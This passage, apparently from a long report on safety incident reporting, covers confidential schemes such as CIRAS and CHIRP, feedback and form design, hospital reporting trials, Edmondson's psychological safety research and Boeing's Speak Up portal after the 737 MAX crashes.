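7. Once the case is closed, CIRAS destroys any identifying details it holds.

CIRAS also asks reporters to tell nobody that they have been in touch. It says that it has never breached confidentiality.

The aim of removing details is to leave enough people who could have sent the report. For example, a station might have 400 staff, 30 of whom dispatch trains. Suppose three dispatchers were on duty the night a train left while a safety camera was out of order, and only one was on that platform. An account that gives the station, job, night and platform would identify that person. Omitting the platform leaves three possible reporters, also omitting the night leaves 30, and also omitting the job leaves all 400. The analyst might therefore write only that trains sometimes leave the station while a camera is not working.

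That version protects the dispatcher but makes the problem harder to fix. The company can check its cameras, but it can't look up that night's roster to see whether the platform was short of staff. Confidential schemes have to make this trade-off with every report, and the smaller the group, the more detail they have to leave out.

In a small team, removing everything that could identify the reporter may leave nothing to send. If only two people saw a near-miss, each will know that the other reported it, whatever the analyst removes. The Edinburgh intensive care unit described in *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting* had eight beds and about a dozen staff on each shift. Even when a form doesn't ask for a name, the person running a local scheme like this one can often work out from the shift pattern who filled it in. Five people testing one AI model would have the same difficulty. Transparency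 International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* makes a similar point about whistleblowing, where the content of a disclosure can reveal its source.

A scheme can sometimes protect reporters' identities by waiting and combining similar reports from several places. In its early years CIRAS gave rail managers only a summary every three months, and CHIRP has used newsletter editorials to raise general issues from reports it could not disguise well enough to print. Neither approach helps when a fault at one site needs fixing this week. If the event itself identifies the reporter, keeping the name secret adds little protection, and the reporter has to rely on indemnity and on how managers behave.

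In its early years, CIRAS staff typed up each report without identifying details, returned the original form to the sender and kept no copy, so nobody could later connect a record to a person. CIRAS must now keep the reporter's contact details until the case closes because it relays the company's response. This gives reporters better feedback, but CIRAS holds information that could leak for a longer time.

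### Line manager, safety office or outside body

In most companies staff report to their line manager, who knows the work and can disconnect a faulty machine at once. But the manager may have caused the problem, and usually has some influence over the reporter's career. Managers also lose reports. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting* mentions completed forms found at the bottom of supervisors' desks and in waste-paper baskets.

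Swedish air traffic control kept the local manager as the first recipient but made reports harder to lose. The manager passed each one to a specially trained "gatekeeper", who registered it and sent it to the department that could fix the problem. Reporters could follow their reports on a computer system. Staff reported openly, even about matters as small as a failed light bulb. Other national systems send reports through supervisors but offer an independent route for anyone who wants to criticize a supervisor.

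A company can instead send reports to a safety office. Operators in the organization that Dekker and Laursen studied wrote more detailed reports after safety staff replaced line managers as the recipients, although the reports became confidential at the same time. Safety staff who work alongside the people they investigate may still be reluctant to implicate friends.

If the safety office answers to the head of operations, the person who controls its budget may also be responsible for a staff shortage it wants to criticize. Answering to the board instead reduces the pressure to stay quiet and gives the office access to people who can approve expensive repairs. According to *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting*, managers may otherwise accept only recommendations they can carry out quickly, and longer-term changes often need the board's support.

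An outside body offers the clearest separation, as when NASA took over ASRS from the FAA, but it isn't the only way to earn trust. The Edinburgh unit's reports went to David Wright, a consultant there. He and a senior nurse analysed them and made changes themselves. Staff submitted 698 reports in ten years, but fewer came in when Wright was not running the scheme. A small unit can evidently do well with a recipient staff know and respect, but it may struggle to replace that person.

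### CHIRP and CIRAS

CHIRP and CIRAS are both independent of the companies whose staff report to them. CHIRP tells aviation staff that their company's reporting system, or the regulator's, should be their first choice, and that CHIRP is for people who fear reprisals or have got nowhere through the normal route. CIRAS does not require people to report internally first. It can also take a concern to a different company, such as a contractor or client, which a worker's own safety office may find hard to do.

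The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, is the only funder of CHIRP's aviation work but has no access to its database, according to CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). The regulator receives only anonymized information, including summaries of what staff have reported about particular companies. CHIRP contacts a reporter's employer only if the reporter agrees.

CHIRP accepted 477 aviation reports in 2024–25, compared with an average of 797 a year from 2014 to 2019. The table shows the five largest groups of reporters, and the totals include smaller groups.

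| Group | Average, 2014–19 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin crew | 635 | 431 | 317 | 354 |
| Commercial flight crew | 86 | 136 | 98 | 52 |
| General aviation | 38 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Engineers | 18 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| Air traffic controllers | 10 | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| All aviation reports | 797 | 647 | 489 | 477 |

CHIRP's maritime programme received 300 reports from individuals in 2024–25, above its five-year average of 224. Companies also shared 980 of their internal reports with it. These companies seem to use CHIRP to spread lessons to other ships as well as to hear from staff who might not otherwise speak up.

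CIRAS received 250 reports in 2019–20, according to its *Here's what people told us about in 2019/2020*. In 2025/26, it heard from train crew more than from any other group, and considerably more often than the year before. Operations managers were also among the five most common groups, so junior staff aren't the only ones who use the scheme. The most common theme was local practice that departed from the rules. One reporter described staff using several different methods to dispatch the same type of train from the same platform.

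### What distance from the work costs

An outside body can't walk over and inspect a machine, and it may know less about the job than the people who report to it. CHIRP's aviation programme had the equivalent of only 2.2 full-time staff in 2023–24, so CHIRP relies on nearly 200 volunteers across aviation and shipping, who sit on advisory boards and review the reports. The whole charity spent £537,805 in 2024–25, or about £690 for each report from an individual. The total also paid for newsletters, conferences and handling the companies' 980 reports, but it is a lot for a single employer to spend on its own scheme.

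Outside bodies also depend on others to act on reports. CHIRP raised 69 aviation reports with companies or regulators in 2024–25, equal to about one in seven of those it accepted. One airline then gave crews more time between reporting for duty and leaving the gate, because getting through the terminal was taking longer. In shipping, CHIRP has no official connection with the flag states, the countries where ships are registered. It approached 15 of them that year and says 13 acted on its concerns.

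That is a good response for a body that can't give orders, but CHIRP was judging its own results, and action by a flag state does not necessarily make ships safer. For example, several flag states agreed to speak to captains and owners about unsafe work at height on superyachts, but reports of it had not fallen.

Using an outside body also takes time. CHIRP's exchanges with companies can last several months, and CIRAS tells people to use company channels for any immediate risk. Confidentiality makes it difficult to help the reporter. A manager would normally take a badly shaken controller off duty after a near-collision, but a confidential scheme can't arrange this without making colleagues suspicious.

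*The Anatomy of Incident Reporting* does not rank the reporting structures because so little was known about their effects. Still, their advantages and drawbacks suggest that most organizations should send routine near-misses to an internal safety office that answers to the board and records reporters' names but keeps them from managers. The office is close enough to investigate quickly and has less reason than a line manager to bury a report. An outside scheme is most useful for people who don't trust that office or whose concern involves another company. An anonymous form makes more sense as a last resort than as the main route.

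### Does heavy use mean that staff distrust their managers?

In its warning about heavy use of a confidential scheme, SKYbrary assumes that people who trust their own safety office have little need to go elsewhere. Some of CHIRP's experience fits this. CHIRP attributes its small number of reports from air traffic controllers to well-established reporting inside their companies. Many flight crew who wrote to it in 2024–25 distrusted their managers, and some were worried about using their company's reporting system.

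But people also use confidential schemes for reasons other than distrust. Cabin crew sent CHIRP nearly three-quarters of its aviation reports in 2024–25, and CHIRP says many of them simply want to know whether a roster is legal. Few private pilots belong to an organization with its own safety system, so CHIRP is often the only place they can report a minor near-miss. A scheme's rules also affect how many reports it receives. ASRS now receives more reports in two days than CHIRP's aviation programme does in a year. The US has far more flying, but American pilots can also earn a waiver by reporting to ASRS, whereas CHIRP asks people to try the normal channels first.

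Light use of a reporting channel can also be a bad sign. Ground handlers and security staff sent CHIRP only six reports in 2024–25. CHIRP has blamed the low numbers on short-term employment, which makes people reluctant to draw attention to themselves. It also suspects that engineers may be reluctant to report outside their companies.

Flight crew reports to CHIRP fell from 98 to 52 in a year, and CHIRP said it did not yet know whether to be concerned or reassured. Pilots may have begun to trust their employers more, lost faith in CHIRP, or never heard of it. The remaining reports show distrust of employers, which makes the first explanation less convincing, but people who write to CHIRP are probably more distrustful than those who don't.

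Asking reporters whether they tried their employer first, and what happened, is more informative. CIRAS has collected figures on whether they tried. Suppose CIRAS receives 20 reports in a year about each of two rail companies. At one, all 20 people had already reported internally and heard nothing back, so the company needs to improve its feedback. At the other, nobody had dared to report internally, so a faster reply would not help.

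Managers who treat every outside report as a mark against them have a reason to discourage staff from using the scheme, just as a bonus for a clean injury record discourages people from reporting injuries. But when CIRAS surveyed its member companies, 79% thought it raised concerns that they might otherwise miss. The respondents had chosen to join, so they were likely to think well of it.

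## Do feedback and an easy form keep reports coming?

Reason wanted feedback to be quick and useful, and reporting to be easy, but researchers have rarely tested either condition on its own. The two can also conflict, because an easier form brings in more reports for the same analysts to answer.

### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose the pilot who misread the confusing chart sends in a report. She could get four kinds of feedback:

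- an acknowledgement that the report has arrived
- the outcome of her own report, such as a decision to redraw the chart or a reason for leaving it alone
- lessons for everybody, such as a newsletter article warning other crews about the chart
- a visible fix, which here would be a new chart

When a pilot reports a problem with a chart, a computer can send the acknowledgement, but she learns only that her report didn't get lost. Somebody has to investigate before anyone can tell her the outcome. A newsletter can show pilots who have never reported that reports are useful, but if it doesn't mention her chart, she won't know what happened to her report. A new chart protects every crew, though she may not connect it with her report unless somebody tells her.

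Hospitals seem to be better at spreading lessons than at telling staff what came of their reports. British researchers examined 23 healthcare reporting systems that, according to published descriptions, could turn reports into safer care. More than 90% sent staff newsletters or similar publications, and 70% could make a quick interim response to a danger. Only 39% told the person who filed a report what came of it. Ordinary hospitals probably did worse, since the researchers chose systems with some record of acting on reports.

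A survey at four Danish hospital units found that feedback often did not reach people who reported incidents from another department. The respondents were patient safety representatives, the staff who handle incident reports in each department. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 79% often or always told a reporter in their own department about a planned fix, compared with 30% for a reporter in another department and 13% for one in another hospital. Only about a third often or always checked whether a fix had worked. The representatives were describing their own work, so the true figures may be lower.

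This gap is a particular problem for near-misses, because the person who catches an error often doesn't work where it began. When a nurse catches a dispensing error, the pharmacy has to fix the cause, and the nurse, as an outside reporter, is less likely to hear about the fix.

Newsletters don't fully make up for this. *Exploring patient safety culture and opportunities for improvement* found that staff in a Dutch paediatric intensive care unit wanted to know more about the outcomes of reports, even though they already received a monthly newsletter about them. One nurse asked to hear about "the little things" as well as the big ones.

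### How much work should a report take?

In 2003 a trial in six South Australian hospitals gave staff several ways to report. A one-page form replaced the old three-page one, and a free telephone line let staff dictate a report to a registered nurse at any hour. Intensive care staff at the city hospitals could also report online. Over 40 weeks, staff in the units with the new options made 1,275 reports.

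| Method | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-page form | 1,005 | 79% |
| Telephone | 264 | 21% |
| Online | 6 | Under 1% |

The comparison is unfair to online reporting because few of the staff could use it, and hospital staff in 2003 were probably less used to computers than they are now. Electronic forms can still be hard to use. In the UK maternity service, staff had login problems and the forms were complicated.

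The average call took 9 minutes 20 seconds, so telephoning may not have been quicker than filling in a one-page form. Its main advantage was probably convenience, since 57% of telephone reports came outside office hours. Staff at the regional hospitals made only 4% of their reports by telephone, compared with 32% in the cities. The regional units were the first to use the line, and a few inexperienced operators took a long time over each report.

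The calls lasted about 41 hours in total, while the line was open for more than 6,700 hours. To afford such a line, a hospital would need to share it with other hospitals or give the nurse other work between calls.

Telephone and form reports also covered somewhat different problems. Human performance accounted for 7.2% of telephone reports and 2.3% of form reports, while documentation problems accounted for 4.9% and 13.1%. Staff may find it easier to describe a colleague's mistake to a nurse on the telephone than to write it down, but different people may also have chosen different methods.

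A short form can also leave out what an analyst needs. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only 32–65% of hospital reports contained useful information about the working conditions behind an incident. The paper proposes asking nurses for more detailed reports on fewer problems. The nurses on a unit help choose one recurring medication problem and take an online course in describing its causes. For the next three months, staff running the scheme remind them at shift changes to report that problem, especially near-misses. Investigators then interview nurses for 10 to 15 minutes each, and the unit hears what contributed to the problem and what its managers plan to do.

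Each report takes a nurse more work under this scheme, but it is clearer what to report and more likely that she will hear the result. Seferian and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Patient Safety* in March 2026 that the scheme was workable and that nurses liked it in pilots on three units of a Los Angeles hospital. The pilots were too small and uncontrolled to show whether the scheme improves reporting. A trial that randomly assigned 20 nursing units to the scheme or to usual care should provide better evidence.

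### A trial of the whole package

The new form and telephone line in South Australia were part of a larger package, which the researchers designed after the survey of doctors and nurses by Evans and colleagues. Ten hospital units received it and ten carried on as before. The researchers allocated units at random in the regional hospitals, but in the cities they had trouble recruiting and matched similar units instead. The package addressed each of the barriers that staff had named:

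- Education: manuals, posters and meetings explained what to report, why near-misses mattered and what legal protection reporters had.
- Fear: reports went first to the hospital's patient safety manager, because staff had complained that some nurse managers used reports against them. Only the patient safety manager handled anonymous reports.
- Effort: staff could use the one-page form or the telephone.
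- Feedback: staff received four newsletters and heard about incidents at department meetings. Reporters got a personal reply if they classed the incident as having killed or lastingly harmed the patient, or led to more surgery or a longer stay.

Managers could also attend a two-day workshop on investigating incidents.

On the wards, the package added 60.3 reports per 10,000 bed-days, after allowing for the change in the control units (95% confidence interval 23.8 to 96.8). A bed-day is one patient in a bed for one day, so a full 30-bed ward would send one extra report every five or six days. Emergency departments sent an additional 39.5 reports per 10,000 attendances (17.0 to 62.0). The researchers found no improvement in intensive care, where they could not give 240 doctors and nurses enough teaching and feedback.

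Reports also doubled during the trial in the medical and surgical control units, which did not receive the package. Some staff worked in both kinds of unit, and a statewide programme was meanwhile training people to investigate incidents. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted this background rise as part of the package's effect. But if staff carried the new methods into the control units, the trial understated that effect.

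### Which parts worked?

The South Australian trial is good evidence for the whole package on wards and in emergency departments, but it can't show how much each part contributed. For example, none of the ten units kept the old form while receiving everything else, so we can't tell how many reports came from cutting two pages from the form.

There is some evidence that feedback increases reporting. Three units held at least three feedback sessions for doctors, and their doctors sent more reports than those in the other seven units combined. The feedback may not explain the difference, because doctors who attend meetings about incidents may be keener on reporting anyway. In the regional units, where general practitioners did much of the work, the researchers managed only two sessions because so few of the practitioners took part.

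The trial also provides very little evidence about personal replies to near-miss reports. About one in ten reports qualified for a personal reply, and all of those described harm. Someone who reported catching an error before it reached the patient would have had to wait for feedback in a newsletter or a meeting.

Some of the increase may have come from the new option to report without going through line managers. Anonymous reports rose by 20.2 per 10,000 bed-days and attendances combined. Incidents of a kind that often implicated line managers made up 17.9% of anonymous reports, compared with 11.7% of named reports.

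There is also some evidence that education increases reporting. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* compared residents (doctors in specialist training) at a hospital that ran a patient safety course with a control group. Residents at the course hospital filed 19 reports in the eight months before the course began and 44 in the eight months after, or 0.15 and 0.32 per resident. The increase lasted at least another eight months, while reporting in the control group did not change. Most of the residents had said before the course that they intended to report incidents, so the course seems to have affected their behavior more than their intentions. However, residents at the hospital who hadn't taken the course also reported more, which could mean that its lessons spread to them or that something else had changed at the hospital.

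Teaching doesn't always have this effect. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* tested a game about patient safety on junior doctors at two hospitals. Reporting changed significantly at one hospital but not at the other, where nearly three-quarters of the doctors surveyed said they discussed concerns informally.

Few studies of whole packages have been rigorous. Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* summarizes a systematic review that found only four studies good enough to include, none of them randomized. One compared changes in a group that received a new reporting system with changes in a group that did not, and found a significant increase in reporting. The other three tracked reports over time, before and after a change. Only one found a significant increase, which took nine months to appear. The reviewers said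 they could not draw conclusions for clinical practice. This evidence does not support claims that features such as feedback can raise reporting tenfold.

A more recent trial in primary care randomly assigned groups of staff to a multi-part risk management programme or a control group. According to *A multifaceted risk management program to improve the reporting rate*, staff reported about 0.8 incidents per full-time worker per year before the programme, when they had only a reporting system. Other studies suggested a usual rate of 0.2 to 0.3. Reporting then fell in both groups of the trial.

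The researchers suggested that people had grown tired of reporting, or had reported urgent problems first and lost interest once those were dealt with. Some teams may also have been disappointed to be in the control group. Without a control group, the fall in reporting could have looked like a result of the programme, just as the rise in South Australia's control units could have looked like a result of the package. An organization that launches a reporting scheme should probably expect an early burst of reports and wait at least a year before deciding whether the scheme works.

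To find out whether an easier form or better feedback brings in more reports, researchers would need four sets of wards. One would get a short form, one would get prompt personal replies, one would get both and one would get neither.

### When an easier form slows the replies

An invented safety office shows how the two conditions can conflict. Its analysts can investigate and answer 25 reports a week, and staff send in 20. If reports arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time to a reply:

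average weeks to a reply = 1 ÷ (reports the office can answer each week − reports that arrive each week)

With 20 reports a week, the average is a fifth of a week, or one working day. The office then introduces a shorter form.

| Reports arriving each week | Average time to a reply |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 working day |
| 22 | 1.7 working days |
| 24 | 5 working days |
| 30 | Grows every week |

Going from 20 reports a week to 24 makes the wait five times as long, because the office then has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy week. At 30 reports a week it can never catch up. The backlog grows by five reports a week, so after 20 weeks 100 reports are waiting, and a new one will take about four weeks to reach the front.

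Slow replies may then discourage staff. If each extra week of waiting cuts reports by two a week, the backlog will stop growing when the wait reaches two and a half weeks. Staff will then send 30 − (2 × 2.5) = 25 reports a week, which is as many as the office can answer. Reporters will wait two and a half weeks instead of a day, and the five reports a week that staff no longer send may not be the least important. These problems could be missed because the office will still receive a quarter more reports than it did with the old form.

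Real managers describe the same problem. In interviews for *Acting between guidelines and reality*, first-line healthcare managers said they wanted to analyse every report and reply to its author, but there were too many, so they left the "minor" ones unattended. In the South Australian trial, unit managers had to handle many more reports with no extra time or money. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary on patient safety research, argues that healthcare systems collect too much data and do too little with it.

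Leaving minor incidents until last saves time, but if managers judge severity by the harm done, every near-miss gets handled last. They should instead rank reports by what could have happened, so that a potentially fatal dose caught in time comes before a bruise.

The invented office could restore one-day replies at 30 reports a week by hiring enough analysts to answer 35, which is 40% more than before. A cheaper option is to group repeated reports. If ten of the 30 describe problems the office is already investigating, and each takes a fifth of the usual time to log and answer, the weekly work is equivalent to 20 + (10 × 0.2) = 22 full investigations, which the current analysts can manage. Seferian and colleagues say many hospital reports describe similar events, so the saving could be considerable.

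An automatic acknowledgement with an honest estimate of the wait would also take the analysts almost no work. ASRS handles its volume in much the same way, returning the strip and publishing a newsletter instead of writing to every reporter about the outcome.

### How companies answer people who speak up

Companies' whistleblowing channels have the same trouble with feedback. EU law requires organizations with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and to tell the whistleblower within three months how they have handled it. In *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures*, Vandekerckhove (2026) analysed 126 assessments that compliance staff and others had made of their own organizations' channels with a free online tool.

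Only 55.2% of respondents said they always acknowledged a report within seven days, and 17.6% didn't know whether or when they did. After that, 44.1% gave feedback within three months, 44.9% waited until the case ended, however long that took, and 11.0% gave none.

Few of these organizations could tell whether their channels led to improvements. When they evaluated their systems, 45.2% looked at how long it took to acknowledge a report, 34.9% at how many reports led to corrective action, and 31.7% at whether the action had worked. An organization that measures only acknowledgement times could rate its system highly without fixing any of the problems reported.

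The sample is not representative. People had used the tool 445 times, and Vandekerckhove included only the 126 assessments that were at least 90% complete. About a fifth of those organizations operated entirely outside the EU, where the directive may not apply to them. Compliance staff who assess their channels probably work for organizations that take those channels more seriously than most, so the average company may well do worse.

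Managers also often fail to respond when people raise concerns with them. In an earlier study of more than 800 whistleblowing cases, Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips found that people were more often ignored than punished after first raising a concern, usually with a direct manager. Many then tried someone else inside the organization.

An investigator can't always tell the reporter everything, for example when a colleague has been disciplined. ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, suggests explaining why details are limited and describing the next steps, likely timing and possible outcomes. Vandekerckhove advises replying even when an investigation finds no wrongdoing, to explain the lack of evidence or why the reporter may have been mistaken. A near-miss scheme could similarly explain a decision to leave a chart unchanged.

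Vandekerckhove also describes an engineering company that tried to rebuild trust after a scandal by opening two channels, one for reports and one for questions. At first staff mostly asked questions, which felt safer because they weren't accusing anybody. Once they saw the compliance team answering, they began to use the reporting channel more. The company had also strengthened its compliance department, so the answers may not fully explain the increase. It took more than seven years to build what Vandekerckhove calls a culture of trust.

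## What do managers add that a reporting system cannot?

A safety office can shorten a form and keep names secret, but it doesn't control how a manager responds when a nurse says she nearly gave a patient the wrong drug. The manager may thank her or ask why she wasn't concentrating. Reason's conditions do little to govern that response, because indemnity doesn't prevent a sarcastic reply and confidentiality doesn't help someone who reports in person. If managers' responses affect reporting, teams that work under the same rules should differ in what they report.

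### Eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, found such a difference in hospitals. She expected units with better managers to make fewer drug errors, but in 1996 she reported the opposite. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her paper, she studied eight units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working separately from her looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted near-misses as well as errors that had injured a patient. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days.

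Edmondson also sent a questionnaire to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of them (55%) returned it. She then used a rank correlation to compare each unit's average answers with its rate of recorded errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the units by their ratings and by their recorded errors gave the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| What staff rated | Correlation with recorded errors |
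|---|---|
| The nurse manager's coaching | .74 |
| The nurse manager's direction setting | .74 |
| The unit's performance | .76 |
| Relationships within the unit | .74 |
| Willingness to report errors | .55 (not significant) |
| Mistakes are not held against you | .44 (not significant) |

Investigators recorded more errors in units whose staff rated their manager and unit more highly. Either these units made more mistakes, or their staff were more willing to let others find out about them.

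Edmondson had several reasons to prefer the second explanation. The relationship became slightly stronger when she allowed for how ill patients were, so sicker patients in well-run units are unlikely to explain it. The ratings were also unrelated to harm that nobody could have prevented, such as a reaction to a correctly prescribed drug, so the pattern was confined to events that involved a human mistake.

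She also separated the errors by how the investigators had found them. Errors known only because staff volunteered them had a correlation of .79 with the manager's coaching. For errors also found in the charts, the correlation was .31, which was not statistically significant. If well-run units had really made more mistakes, more errors should have turned up in their charts too. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, although one unit was clearly out of place.

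With only eight units, the comparison between volunteered and charted errors is weak. A standard approximation gives the .31 correlation a 95% confidence interval of about −.5 to .8, which includes .79, so the difference could be chance. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those that came to light, and she treated the idea that open units also make fewer mistakes as speculation. Her result is still a reason not to assume that the unit with the most recorded errors is the worst.

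It also suggests that a good reporting channel isn't enough. The written reports were confidential and went to outside investigators, yet staff seem to have volunteered more errors in units whose managers they rated highly.

### How staff work out whether it is safe

Staff could see the differences between managers every day. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers of the more punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse in one of those units said she had felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after a mistake. Managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Because units in the same hospital could differ so much, Edmondson thought a unit's openness about mistakes depended on the small group and its leaders.

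Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined team psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Admitting an error or asking for help is such a risk because it can make someone look incompetent, even if nobody will discipline them. She tested the idea at an office-furniture company, where 427 members of 51 teams responded to statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". People on the same team tended to agree about whether it was safe, but views could differ between teams. Differences between teams accounted for about 39% of the variation in answers about safety, compared with only 3% of the variation in how motivated individuals felt.

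Teams that felt safer also said they did more to learn from their work, including discussing errors and seeking feedback (a correlation of .80). The same people answered both sets of questions, so a contented team might have rated everything highly. Edmondson also asked managers outside each team to rate its learning, and the correlation with the team's sense of safety was still .60. But these managers barely distinguished between teams that learned and teams that performed well, so their ratings may partly reflect a good general impression. She did not count error reports.

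Edmondson argues that teammates agree because they share the same experiences. When somebody admits a mistake and others respond with interest, everyone present learns that admitting mistakes is safe. People pay particular attention to how the leader reacts.

An invented example shows how much one bad reaction can matter. A new nurse thinks her manager is equally likely to be fair or harsh. A fair manager punishes one report in 20, and a harsh one punishes one in two. She sees him humiliate a colleague for reporting an error. A harsh manager is ten times as likely as a fair one to do this, so she now thinks there is a 91% chance that he is harsh. Harsh managers also respond well half the time, so each good response she sees reduces the odds that he is harsh by slightly less than half. She needs to see four good responses before she thinks he is more likely to be fair than harsh.

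Staff who see a manager humiliate a colleague for reporting a near-miss will probably report less. The manager then has fewer chances to respond well, and staff may never see a better response. Edmondson's 1996 model has the same loop, in which a manager's behaviour creates a climate of openness or fear that then sustains itself. Confidentiality can add to the problem, because staff who don't know who sent a report can't see that the sender came to no harm.

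### Do open managers hear more?

Researchers on "employee voice" study when staff bring information or ideas that could improve an organization to someone with the authority to act, including when the news is unwelcome. For *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees of a restaurant chain and separately followed 223 of its shift managers. They compared managerial openness (showing staff that their input is welcome) with a more inspirational style of leadership. Both were associated with staff speaking up in the first study, but only openness was associated with it in the second, which ran for ten months and accounted for how much people had spoken up before.

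The effects were small. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, the leadership measures explained an additional 6% of the differences in how much people spoke up in the first study and 2% in the second. The second figure would have been 8% without the adjustment for earlier behaviour, so much of the apparent effect of open managers may have come from people who already spoke up. But the adjustment could hide a real effect, because managers may have encouraged some of that earlier behaviour.

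Detert and Burris thought openness might matter more in other jobs, since restaurant workers who fall out with a manager can easily find similar work nearby. Specialists with only a few possible employers have more to lose. The link between a manager's openness and staff speaking up was also stronger among shift managers with better performance ratings, so an open manager may still hear little from the people whose work causes most concern.

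A good immediate manager may not be enough. In interviews for *Speaking up to higher-ups*, employees explaining why speaking up seemed risky or futile cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. For example, a nurse who has seen the hospital's chief executive dismiss somebody may still hesitate to report a near-miss, even if the ward manager welcomes every report.

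### Does feeling safe make people report?

These studies are consistent with the claim that psychological safety increases reporting, but they don't prove it. Most rely on surveys, including a more recent one of over 650 nurses and nurse managers described in PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023). Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who report an error and suffer no consequences will probably feel safer afterwards. Or a third factor, such as good staffing, could produce both, since a well-staffed ward may have a calmer manager and more time to fill in forms.

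Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* describes a Belgian study in which researchers asked 54 nursing teams whether their head nurse's actions matched his or her words on safety, then looked at error reporting six months later. The delay makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't remove the influence of a third factor such as staffing.

The State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, which summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, describes many of the links between psychological safety and its supposed causes and effects as moderate. It estimates a 20% chance that the results have some other explanation, based on judgement rather than calculation.

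A better test would randomly assign some ward managers to training in how to respond to reports and leave the others to carry on as before. Researchers would then compare what staff reported with errors found independently, for example by observers.

### Boeing's Speak Up portal

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2019 Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees could confidentially report concerns about safety, quality or ethics. A 2020 law required an expert panel to review the company's safety management. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. The FAA published the panel's findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

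Employees preferred telling their manager to using any of the reporting systems, including Speak Up. Interviewees distrusted the portal's anonymity. Staff did not understand which system to use for what, and did not consistently hear what came of their reports. The managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate reports from their own part of the company, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation.

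The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded or resolved the concerns that staff raised with managers. The concerns did not consistently enter the company's safety management system, so staff at other factories might never hear about them.

Boeing never met Reason's five conditions, so its case does not show that they are insufficient. Managers could investigate their own staff, feedback was unreliable and employees doubted that their names would be protected. The case does show that a reporting portal achieves little if staff distrust the people behind it. Boeing had also asked employees to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022, which gave them little financial reason to listen.

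The fear mattered most among the more than 1,000 Boeing staff who carry out inspections and approvals for the FAA, because they must be free to rule against their employer. Boeing had reorganized the unit to protect them, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. Some members of the unit said that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or changed their assignments without their asking.

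The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative, so it can't show what share of employees feared retaliation. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. But Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that the FAA found a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the approval staff to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, after that person had already concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

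That finding was part of a case covering September 2023 to February 2024, for which Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026. The payment became public only in September, when Reuters published *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

The FAA had by then accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). In July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the authority to certify 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In November, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said the company needed to stay close to factory workers so that difficult safety information kept flowing as output rose (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). He also stressed protecting employees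 who raise concerns, the German aviation site airliners.de reported (*Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*).

In August 2026, two former managers said the underlying problems persisted, while Boeing claimed significant progress, according to Zonebourse's *Boeing : huit ans après les crashs des 737 MAX*. Neither side is neutral, and the FAA's decision on certification doesn't measure whether staff trust Speak Up. Repeating the panel's interviews would be more informative, as would checking how many concerns raised with managers now reach the safety system.

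### What a manager does with a report

Several of the panel's recommendations concern what happens after somebody reports. Combined with Edmondson's work, they suggest what a manager should do, although these steps are inferences and no trial here supports them as a set. Suppose a nurse says she picked up the wrong vial because it looked like the right one, and noticed just in time. Her manager should:

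1. Thank her, then ask what happened and what made the mistake easy to make. Her colleagues will probably hear about this first reaction, whatever the official policy is.
2. Deal with the immediate danger by separating the two kinds of vial before the next drug round.
3. Record the near-miss in the hospital's system that day, and ask whether she wants her name left out. The panel wanted Boeing to document and track concerns that staff raised informally with supervisors.
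4. Pass the investigation to the safety office, particularly if it might criticize the manager's own decisions, such as how many nurses were on duty.
5. Tell her when she will hear back, and give her an answer on that date even if nothing is going to change.
6. With her permission, tell the team what she noticed and what has changed. This is also a good time for the manager to describe a mistake of his or her own.
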